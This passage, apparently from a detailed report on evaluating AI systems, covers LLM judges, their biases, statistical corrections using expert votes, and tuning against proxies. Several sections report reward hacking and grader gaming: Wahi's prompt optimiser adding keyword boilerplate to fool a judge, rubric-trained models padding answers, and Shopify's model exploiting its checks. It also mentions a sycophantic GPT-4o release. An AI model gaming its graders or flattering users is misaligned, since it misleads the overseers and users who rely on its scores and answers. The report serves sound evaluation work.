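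The method also failed when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared in early 2025. Judges from late 2024 underestimated them. In maths and science, pairwise judging did no better than the simple assumption in four of the ten periods tested. A proxy that has worked on a series of similar models may therefore fail when a very different one arrives, which is when a company most needs to know whether to switch.

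### Order effects and self-preference

*EuroExec* (2026), a test of AI on European executives' decisions, tried one leading model as a judge and found the same biases that earlier studies had described. Two of them, favouring an answer because of its position on the page and favouring the judge's own answers, can change which system wins.

Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probability that a given proposal was better by up to 25 percentage points. The usual remedy is to run each comparison in both orders and average the results, as Chi and colleagues, Gao and colleagues, and Huang, Zhou and colleagues all did.

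Averaging stops position from helping one system, but it doesn't improve the judge's ability to tell which answer is better. In TASTE, the models most sensitive to order also tended to be the least accurate, even after Baig and colleagues averaged both orders. If a judge always picks whichever memo comes first, the average is a tie, and the company learns nothing about the memos. The share of verdicts that change with the order is therefore a warning sign that the company can check without expert votes.

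Self-preference is harder to measure, because a judge that usually picks its own answers may be picking the better ones. Researchers have therefore looked only at cases where the judge's own answer was worse and counted how often it still chose that answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that this still overstates the bias. A question the judge got wrong is probably hard for it, so it may also be uncertain which answer is right and choose its own by chance.

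Their solution was to replace the judge's bad answer with an equally bad one from another model:

self-preference = P(judge picks its own worse answer) − P(judge picks another model's equally bad answer)

Roytburg and colleagues used this control to repeat the experiments from four earlier papers, with 16 models and nine datasets. On average, the judges' uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the old method measured. About half of the results lost statistical significance.

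Self-preference varied widely between judges. On a reading test, Llama 4 Scout chose its own wrong answers 35.3% of the time, but its self-preference was only 6.5 percentage points on the new measure. Qwen 2.5 7B scored −6.5, meaning it was more likely to choose other models' wrong answers than its own. On open-ended questions, Gemma 2 9B still had a self-preference of 22.9 points.

The correction is sound, and it separates noise from bias. The judge's uncertainty affects every system's answers in a similar way, so only its remaining preference for its own answers biases the comparison. But Roytburg and colleagues tested mostly older models, and for open-ended tasks they used other language models to decide which answer was worse. If those models share the judge's preferences, the method will miss some of the bias.

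Even the smaller effect matters in a close contest, where a tilt of two or three points can decide the winner. The simplest precaution is to use a judge from a company whose models aren't in the test. That doesn't remove biases that many models share, such as favoring confident prose, so the company running the test still needs to compare the judge's verdicts with the lawyers'.

### Correcting the judge with expert votes

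If the company knows how far its judge differs from the lawyers, it can correct the difference. It has the judge compare a large number of pairs, then asks lawyers to vote on a random sample of them. The corrected win rate is:

win rate = judge's average on all pairs + average of (lawyer − judge) on the sample

Suppose the judge compares 5,000 pairs of memos and prefers the new model in 47%. Lawyers vote on a random 400 of those pairs and prefer the new model in 52.5%, while the judge prefers it in 47.5% of the same 400. The difference is five points, so the corrected win rate is 52%.

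This removes the judge's average bias whatever its cause, such as a preference for longer memos or for the model from the judge's own maker. But the correction is uncertain because it comes from only 400 votes. If the judge and lawyers often disagree, the corrected win rate can be almost as uncertain as one based on the lawyers' votes alone.

The company can get a better result by giving the judge less weight:

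win rate = lawyers' average on the sample + *λ* × (judge's average on all pairs − judge's average on the sample)

Setting *λ* = 1 gives the simple correction, and setting *λ* = 0 leaves out the judge's verdicts. When the judge has scored far more pairs than the lawyers, and its verdicts vary about as much as their votes, the best *λ* is close to the correlation *r* between the two. If the judge and lawyers agree on 80% of the sample, *r* is about 0.6.

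| Method | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 5,000 pairs | 47.0% | 45.6% to 48.4% |
| Lawyers alone, 400 pairs | 52.5% | 47.6% to 57.4% |
| Judge with the simple correction | 52.0% | 47.6% to 56.4% |
| Judge with the best weight | 52.2% | 48.2% to 56.2% |

The judge alone picks the wrong model with high confidence. The other three methods favor the right one but can't rule out a tie, so the company would need more votes to claim that the new model is better.

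Another approach uses the judge's error rates. Let *t* be how often the judge picks the new model when lawyers prefer it, and *f* how often it picks the new model when they don't. In the simplest version:

win rate = (judge's win rate − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

In this example, *t* is 76% and *f* is 16%, so the corrected win rate is 51.7%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* uses these two rates in a fuller statistical model and lets them vary between groups of outputs. This matters if, for example, the judge is reliable on contracts but poor on litigation.

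Both methods assume that the lawyers' sample is representative of the pairs the judge scored. An old correction may also be wrong for a new system. If the next model writes much longer memos and the judge gives higher scores for length, last month's five-point correction could shift the result in the wrong direction.

### How many expert votes a judge can save

With unlimited judge scores and the best weight, each expert vote is worth this many ordinary votes:

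gain = 1 / (1 − *r*²)

A correlation of 0.5 gives a gain of 1.33, and a correlation of 0.7 gives 1.96. When each system wins about half the time and nobody declares a tie, *r* is twice the agreement rate minus one. The company can then work out how far a judge would reduce the 465 votes that it needs:

| Judge's agreement with one expert | *r* | Gain | Expert votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, as for the best model in TASTE | 0.20 | 1.04 | 446 |
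| 65.7%, as for GDPval's grader | 0.31 | 1.11 | 419 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 1.33 | 349 |
| 85% | 0.70 | 1.96 | 237 |

A judge as good as GDPval's grader would reduce the number of votes needed by only about 10%. The higher figures may also be unattainable, because lawyers make mistakes too. Even a judge that always reached the right verdict would match a single lawyer only about 82% of the time. Its gain would be about 1.7, and the company would still need roughly 270 votes.

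Unlimited judge scores also require an almost unlimited supply of tasks. The company pays a lawyer about $62.50 to prepare each task, more than a vote costs, so writing thousands of extra tasks for the judge would cost far more than it saved. The method makes sense when tasks already exist, for example if clients allow the company to reuse their past requests.

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's bias can reduce the number of ground-truth labels needed by more than half, even with unlimited tasks.

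A simple case shows where the factor of two comes from. Suppose a model and a judge each answer yes-or-no questions correctly with probability *p*, and the judge marks the model's answer as right whenever it matches its own. The marks are most informative if the two never make a mistake on the same question. In that case:

*r*² = 1 − 1/(2*p*), so gain = 2*p*

If the judge and the model it grades are both right 90% of the time, using the judge reduces the number of labels needed by a factor of at most 1.8. This limit approaches 2 only as both become perfect. At 90% accuracy, the factor is about 1.6 if their mistakes are unrelated. If they always make the same mistakes, the judge marks every answer as right and saves no labels.

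The theorem matters most for the newest models, because a company often has no judge that is clearly better than the model it wants to test. A much more accurate judge can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half, but a company with such a model would probably want to use it to write the memos instead.

### Choosing which pairs the experts check

Lawyers' votes seem most useful on pairs where the judge's verdict is uncertain, so the company may want to send those pairs to the lawyers first. But the average correction from those pairs won't apply to the rest. Ao and colleagues prove that simply averaging a sample selected this way can give the wrong answer even with unlimited expert checks.

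Suppose the judge's confidence is high on 4,000 of the 5,000 pairs and low on the other 1,000. It understates the new model's win rate by 2 points on the high-confidence pairs and 17 points on the low-confidence ones, or 5 points overall. Lawyers check 10% of the high-confidence pairs and 50% of the low-confidence ones. A plain average of these 900 checks gives a correction of 10.3 points, which raises the new model's win rate from 47% to 57.3% instead of the correct 52%.

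The solution is to choose pairs at random with known probabilities, then divide each difference by the probability *π* that lawyers would check that pair:

correction = (1/*N*) × Σ (lawyer − judge) / *π*

Here *N* is the total number of pairs, and the sum covers the pairs that lawyers checked. Each confident pair now counts ten times and each unsure pair twice, which restores the correct five-point average. Every pair must have some chance of being checked. If lawyers never see the pairs on which the judge is confident, they can't discover that it confidently prefers memos with invented cases.

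Ao and colleagues combined this correction with a rule for checking the leading candidates until one is clearly best. In simulations and on customer service data, their methods chose reliably with substantially less human review. Part of the saving came from reusing human labels. Once a reviewer has recorded what a customer wanted, researchers can use that label to score how every system handled the request.

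A lawyer's preference between two memos is less reusable because it can't be used to judge a third. The company would save more by asking its lawyers to record facts that apply to every draft, such as the correct notice period. A code check or model judge could then test each new system's memos against those facts, leaving the lawyers to compare the qualities they can't write down in advance.

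## Why teams iterate on proxies and keep experts for the final test

Several companies say they test changes automatically and bring experts in before a release, but none reports having tested this arrangement against another.

### What companies say they do

In its January 2026 guide, Anthropic tells teams to run automated tests on every change to an AI agent and every model upgrade. It reserves systematic human studies for calibrating model judges and for subjective work judged by human consensus. It also recommends reading a sample of the agent's transcripts weekly. A new team can start with 20 to 50 simple tasks based on real failures, because early changes tend to have large effects.

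Thomson Reuters' *Efficiently evaluating LLMs for legal tasks*, adapted from a 2023 talk, describes how the company, which makes the legal assistant CoCounsel, decides how much effort to spend on a new model based on how promising it is. It first tests each model on more than 10,000 questions with simple prompts. Models that do well are then tested with tailored prompts on realistic work, such as summarising contracts. For this stage, experts write success criteria for each test item, and GPT-4 checks the answers against them. Experts then compare outputs from only the models that pass with those of the model already in use, mainly to make sure the new model doesn't fail on important tasks or unusual cases.

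*Evals for subjective, stateful agents* (Zhu and Arasanipalai, 2026) reports that the video-editing company Descript gets quality, cost and speed results for each model change in under six hours. Its tests replay real users' projects and score the output against rubrics. According to Anthropic, Descript's product team defines the criteria and people periodically check the automated graders.

Abridge, which makes software that writes clinical notes, first uses model judges to check, among other things, that a new model for a medical specialty is at least as good as the general one. Abridge's *Pioneering the Science of AI Evaluation* describes the next step, in which clinicians compare notes from the current and candidate systems without knowing which is which. The company uses an anytime-valid statistical test, so it can stop the comparison as soon as the result is clear. Systems that pass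 then go through a staged rollout.

Harvey also uses lawyers during development. They gave GPT-4.1 an average rating of 5.63 out of 7, compared with 5.10 for GPT-4o, which helped justify the switch to GPT-4.1. Side-by-side reviews also showed that a small change in how the system split documents into chunks made its answers more helpful and better grounded in the sources. Harvey believes it would probably have missed this improvement without the lawyers.

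Before rebuilding its tool for searching US company filings, Harvey had lawyers write short answers to dozens of questions. Reviewers preferred the lawyers' answers to the tool's about 70% of the time, which gave the developers a target. After the rebuild, Harvey used expert judgments to rate the tool at 1695 and the human answers at 1689, practically a tie.

### The argument and its arithmetic

The case for using proxies first and experts last has four premises:

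1. Experts' preference is the best available standard for qualities that nobody can check separately.
2. Experts are too slow and expensive to judge every change.
3. Proxies put most changes in the right order.
4. A final expert test catches what the proxies miss.

Suppose the legal software company has 20 candidate prompts. Under ideal conditions, 194 comparisons give it a good chance of detecting a candidate that wins 60% of the time. If each comparison takes an hour, as in GDPval:

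- Testing all 20: 20 × 194 = 3,880 expert hours
- Testing only the finalist: 1 × 194 = 194 expert hours

At 40 hours a week, that is 97 weeks of one lawyer's work compared with fewer than five. At $125 an hour, the cost is $485,000 compared with $24,250. The saving is smaller if experts can drop weak candidates early, but they would still spend a lot of time on prompts the company never uses.

A proxy can be useful here even if it is often wrong, because it can judge so many memos. If a judge agrees with the lawyers on a share *a* of pairs, and its errors are random, then for finding the better system:

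equivalent expert votes ≈ judge's verdicts × (2*a* − 1)²

With 65% agreement, 465 verdicts are worth about 42 votes by experts who never make mistakes. With 75% agreement, they are worth about 116. This is a strong argument for proxies, because the company could not afford even 42 hour-long expert comparisons for every prompt it tries. But the argument assumes that the judge's errors are random, and repeated tuning can make them systematic.

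### What repeated tuning does to a proxy

A team that tunes against a judge keeps every change that raises the score. Some of these changes improve the memos, while others exploit the judge's mistakes. If the judge's agreement with experts was measured on ordinary memos before tuning, it may not hold for memos from a prompt selected over 50 rounds.

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a case from contract and compliance review in which a program repeatedly rewrote a system's prompt to raise its score. One judge, which checked whether the system's reasons for flagging a clause matched a human reviewer's, gave too much weight to certain keywords. The program's new prompt made the system open every explanation with boilerplate full of those keywords. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects.

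This is one engineer's account of systems with small test sets. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how the problem grows. They trained a model on medical questions and rewarded it for each rubric item that a grader model marked as met. At regular intervals, they had three stronger models check whether the answers really met the items for which the model had just begun to earn credit.

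A stronger grader removes much of the problem. With a weak grader, the three models unanimously rejected 39% of the new credits early in training and 65% by the end. With a stronger one, they rejected between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend.

A stronger grader doesn't fix a rubric that leaves things out. After training with the stronger grader, the three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric. When they judged overall quality without it, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, so padding did little to lower an answer's score.

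The reference judges were models, so doctors might have disagreed with them. Training also changes a model far more than a few rounds of prompt editing does. But a legal rubric that rewards each relevant point and barely penalises errors would push a prompt in the same direction.

This problem also occurs in products. According to Shopify's *Building production ready agentic systems*, the company had to update its automatic checks and model judges after a model learned to write customer filters that searched the wrong field.

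Other tuning produces real gains. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) tuned a research agent's prompt and raised its average score on unseen tasks from 0.684 to 0.767. On 12 of those tasks, the gain was 0.129 when scored by a judge from another model family and 0.069 when scored by the judge used in tuning. In *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025), ten graduate students compared outputs from two tuned prompts on 20 examples where the judge had scored one higher. On average, 87% of the students agreed with the judge. Both checks are small and neither used experts in a profession, but they make it unlikely that gains from tuning against a judge are always empty.

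A common precaution is to keep some tasks out of the tuning. On Wahi's largest test set, the pass rate rose 11.1 points on the 81 tuning cases and 10.5 points on the 19 held back. This is good evidence that the prompt hadn't merely adapted to the tuning cases. It is weaker evidence of better work, because keyword boilerplate would fool the same judge on both sets. The company therefore needs more than one kind of check:

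| Check during tuning | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen tasks, same judge | A prompt that works only on the tuning tasks | Tricks that fool the judge on any task |
| A judge from another model family | Tricks that work on only one judge | Biases that many models share |
| A small sample of expert votes | Large gains that experts don't recognise | Small differences |

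### Good candidates that the experts never see

The final test can reject a bad finalist, but it can't recover a good candidate that the proxy has already discarded. Suppose lawyers would prefer one of the 20 prompts to the current one on 60% of tasks, while the other 19 are no better than the current prompt. A judge compares each candidate with the current prompt on 465 memos. If its errors are random and independent between candidates, the best prompt's chances are:

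| Judge's agreement with lawyers | Best prompt comes first | Best prompt is in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 31% | 71% |
| 75% | 61% | 92% |

If a company uses the weaker judge and tests only the top candidate, its lawyers will probably never see the best prompt. Testing the top five would take the lawyers 970 hours at an hour per comparison. This is five times as long as testing one finalist, but a quarter of the time needed to test all 20.

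Even the 65% judge puts the best prompt first far more often than random choice, which would do so only 5% of the time. A proxy can therefore order most changes correctly and still miss the candidate the company most wants.

A faulty test can also hide a large improvement. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce research results. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader had rejected "96.12" for not matching "96.124991…", and that some tasks were ambiguous or impossible to reproduce exactly. With these problems fixed and a less restrictive setup for the agent, the model scored 95%. Anthropic also gives the example of Qodo, a code-review company that was at first unimpressed by the same model because its short coding tests didn't capture gains on longer tasks.

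How a judge scores outputs also matters. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), a model scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts, one answer at a time. Its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores, but choosing the highest-scoring answer to each prompt captured only 21% of the gain over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved. Much of the correlation came from agreement about which prompts had good answers overall, and about two-thirds of the pairs of answers received identical scores.

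In a separate test with two answers per prompt, asking the judge to compare them directly raised the gain from 21% to 61%. The judge chose correctly 66.3% of the time when the gap in quality was small and 94.1% when it was large. Random mistakes matter less when choosing a system than when choosing one answer, but most prompt changes are small, and the judge was least accurate on small differences. The company should therefore use direct comparisons for screening and occasionally send lawyers a randomly chosen reject to check whether the proxy is discarding good work.

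### What the final test can miss

A test with 194 comparisons is sized for a candidate that wins 60% of the time. If the finalist's true win rate is 55%, the test has only about a 28% chance of finding it significantly better. Many small gains can add up to a detectable one, but the final test won't show which changes helped, so a harmful change can get through alongside nine useful ones.

Rare failures are also hard to rule out. If the new system invents a case in 1% of its memos, a test with 194 different memos has an 86% chance of including at least one invented case, and the lawyer still has to notice it. Even if the lawyers check everything and find no invented cases, the true rate could be as high as 1.5% at the 95% confidence level. Code checks on thousands of memos are better for finding this kind of failure.

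By the time of the final test, the team has also finished its work and may have promised customers a release date, so it has reasons to call a bad result a fluke. OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update even though some expert testers felt that something was off. A company can reduce this risk by writing down beforehand which results would stop a release, and by giving the decision to someone who didn't build the system. It should also decide beforehand what to do if the result is inconclusive.

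### Other ways to divide the work

A company can use some of its expert time every week instead of saving it all for the final test. Twenty comparisons of 20 minutes each take less than seven hours a week and add up to 200 votes after ten weeks. One week's votes can't confirm a small improvement, but they can show that lawyers dislike something the judge rewards before the team has built on it for months. This suits a company with a standing panel, especially when its proxy is new or its product is changing quickly.

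Choosing cases carefully can make such samples smaller, but the saving depends on what the experts record. The method in *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (2025) found the best model with 15% to 82% fewer labels than the strongest alternative on 23 datasets. Ao and colleagues compared four systems for classifying customer queries. All four gave the same answer to 338 of 385 queries, so only labels for the other 47 could separate them. Drawing labels from those 47 cut the total cost by 82%. In their work on people's preferences between pairs of answers, using a judge's scores to help choose cases saved only about 3%. Lawyers comparing memos also give preferences, so a company should expect savings closer to 3%.

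A team can also let one trusted expert set the standard. hamel.dev's *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, based on work with more than 30 companies, recommends finding the person whose judgement matters most to the product. That expert marks each output as a pass or fail and explains why, starting with about 30 examples and continuing until no new kinds of failure appear. The team then builds a model judge and refines it until its verdicts match the expert's well enough.

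This is quick and gives developers a consistent target. A pass mark also shows whether a memo is good enough to send. The approach works well for an early product, or when a firm's senior partner has the authority to decide what its memos should look like. It is risky for a product sold to hundreds of firms, because the judge may accurately copy a taste that few customers share. Before a wide release, the company should check the expert's standard against a larger panel.

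For a product with many users, an online A/B test may be the best final test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in task completion from 70% to 72%, a company needs about 8,100 users in each group. A consumer app might reach that number in a day, while a specialised legal product might take months. The outcome also has to appear quickly and cause little harm if it is bad, as when a user does or doesn't finish editing a video. A wrong legal answer fails both conditions if the missed precedent is only discovered in court. When mistakes are serious, it makes more sense to test with experts first and then release the system gradually, as Abridge does.

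Model judges alone can be enough for small changes that are easy to reverse. The cost of a mistake helps show when. If the proxy picks the wrong system 10% of the time and a $24,250 expert test catches 80% of those mistakes, the test pays for itself when a wrong choice costs more than:

$24,250 / (0.10 × 0.80) ≈ $303,000

A slightly worse summary in an internal tool won't cost that much, but losing a large law firm as a customer could.

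Saberidokht's *From weeks to a day* describes how Airbnb tests and ships small model fixes on the same day. Most of the process is automatic, but a fix must not make the model worse in areas that experts have reviewed, and people check outputs with high uncertainty. Airbnb then releases the fix to a small group first and reverses it automatically if something goes wrong.

Airbnb found that its judge's scores drifted by about one percentage point between runs on the same data, while real improvements were often only one to three points. Airbnb now saves the judge's score for each output and reuses it when the output hasn't changed. Saberidokht also considers an improvement not worth releasing if it disappears when another judge scores it. Neither precaution catches faults that all the judges share.

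Teams using any of these arrangements can also cheaply try the system by hand. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 volunteers, most of them technical users, and found that 86% had encountered a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested.

### Rechecking a proxy after a model change

If the company replaces its judge but not its drafting systems, it can run the new judge on pairs that lawyers have already compared. This takes no more expert time and shows whether the new judge agrees with the lawyers more or less often than the old one did. The company should keep a fixed set of these pairs and run the judge on it regularly, in case the provider changes the model without notice. Several runs with the same judge will show how much variation is normal.

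If the drafting model changes, the old pairs aren't enough because none contains the new model's memos. The company needs fresh votes on memos from both models, and it should check which way the judge errs as well as how often.

Suppose lawyers compare 100 new pairs without ties and the judge disagrees with them on 30. If its errors are random and the two models are about equally good, roughly half of the disagreements should favour each model. If the judge sides with the new model in 22 of the 30, it has overstated that model's win rate by:

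(22 − 8) / 100 = 14 percentage points

A judge that favoured neither model would produce a split at least this lopsided only 1.6% of the time, so the company should stop using this judge for the comparison or correct its results. If the disagreements had split 16 to 14, the judge would be just as noisy but would show no sign of favouring either model. At 20 minutes per pair, the check takes about 33 hours.

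A judge that fails the check may improve with better instructions or examples. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) gave its judge 20 examples that people had scored. The judge's agreement with people on ten other samples rose from 0.80 to 0.86, a small gain on a very small test. Wahi rewrote the rubric for a judge of code quality over four rounds without improving the judge. Asking it to give reasons before the score then raised exact agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%.

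The pairs used to improve the judge can't also show how good it is. Wahi tuned a judge until it matched human scores on 80% of 15 code directories, but it matched only 51.9% of the full set of 54. That implies about 41% on the other 39. Those 39 had scores from another model instead of people, which may explain some of the drop. Even so, the company should split its expert votes before it starts, using one part to adjust the judge and the other to test it.

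### When the proxy and the experts disagree

The company should first check that the disagreement is larger than chance would produce. With 194 votes, the lawyers' win rate has a margin of error of about seven points either way. If the new model's win rate is 49% with the lawyers and 53% with the judge, there may be no conflict, but if it is 60% with the judge, there probably is one.

The next step is to look for faults in the test itself, including the experts' labels. In one of Wahi's systems, a software error reversed some human reviewers' decisions and marked an agreement without mandatory tax clauses as compliant. The system had correctly flagged the missing clauses, but the test counted this as a mistake. The program that rewrote the prompt then removed the rules about tax.

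If the test is sound, someone with legal knowledge should read the disputed pairs. Some disputes are factual, such as whether the notice period is 30 or 60 days, and the reader can settle them by checking the contract. Others are about how much an issue matters. In another of Wahi's cases, a system flagged an illegal 36-month term with automatic renewal, but the judge failed it for not flagging a stray semicolon. A human expert overruled the judge. The experts' verdict should decide disputes of this kind. If the experts disagree with each other, the company has to choose which preference to serve.

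The best choice may be a system that doesn't come first on either measure. The version of Vault that Harvey's lawyers liked most had poor citations. Another version had 97% valid citations, took less than half as long as the existing system, and still had an implied win rate of 57% against it. This second version looks like the better product unless the first version's citations can be fixed separately.

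Once the company understands a disagreement, it should correct the proxy and rescore the candidates it rejected earlier, because the same fault may have eliminated some good ones. The next finalist then needs new memos. A system no better than the current one has about a 2.5% chance of passing a final test by luck. If the team tests five such versions, the chance that at least one passes rises to about 12%.
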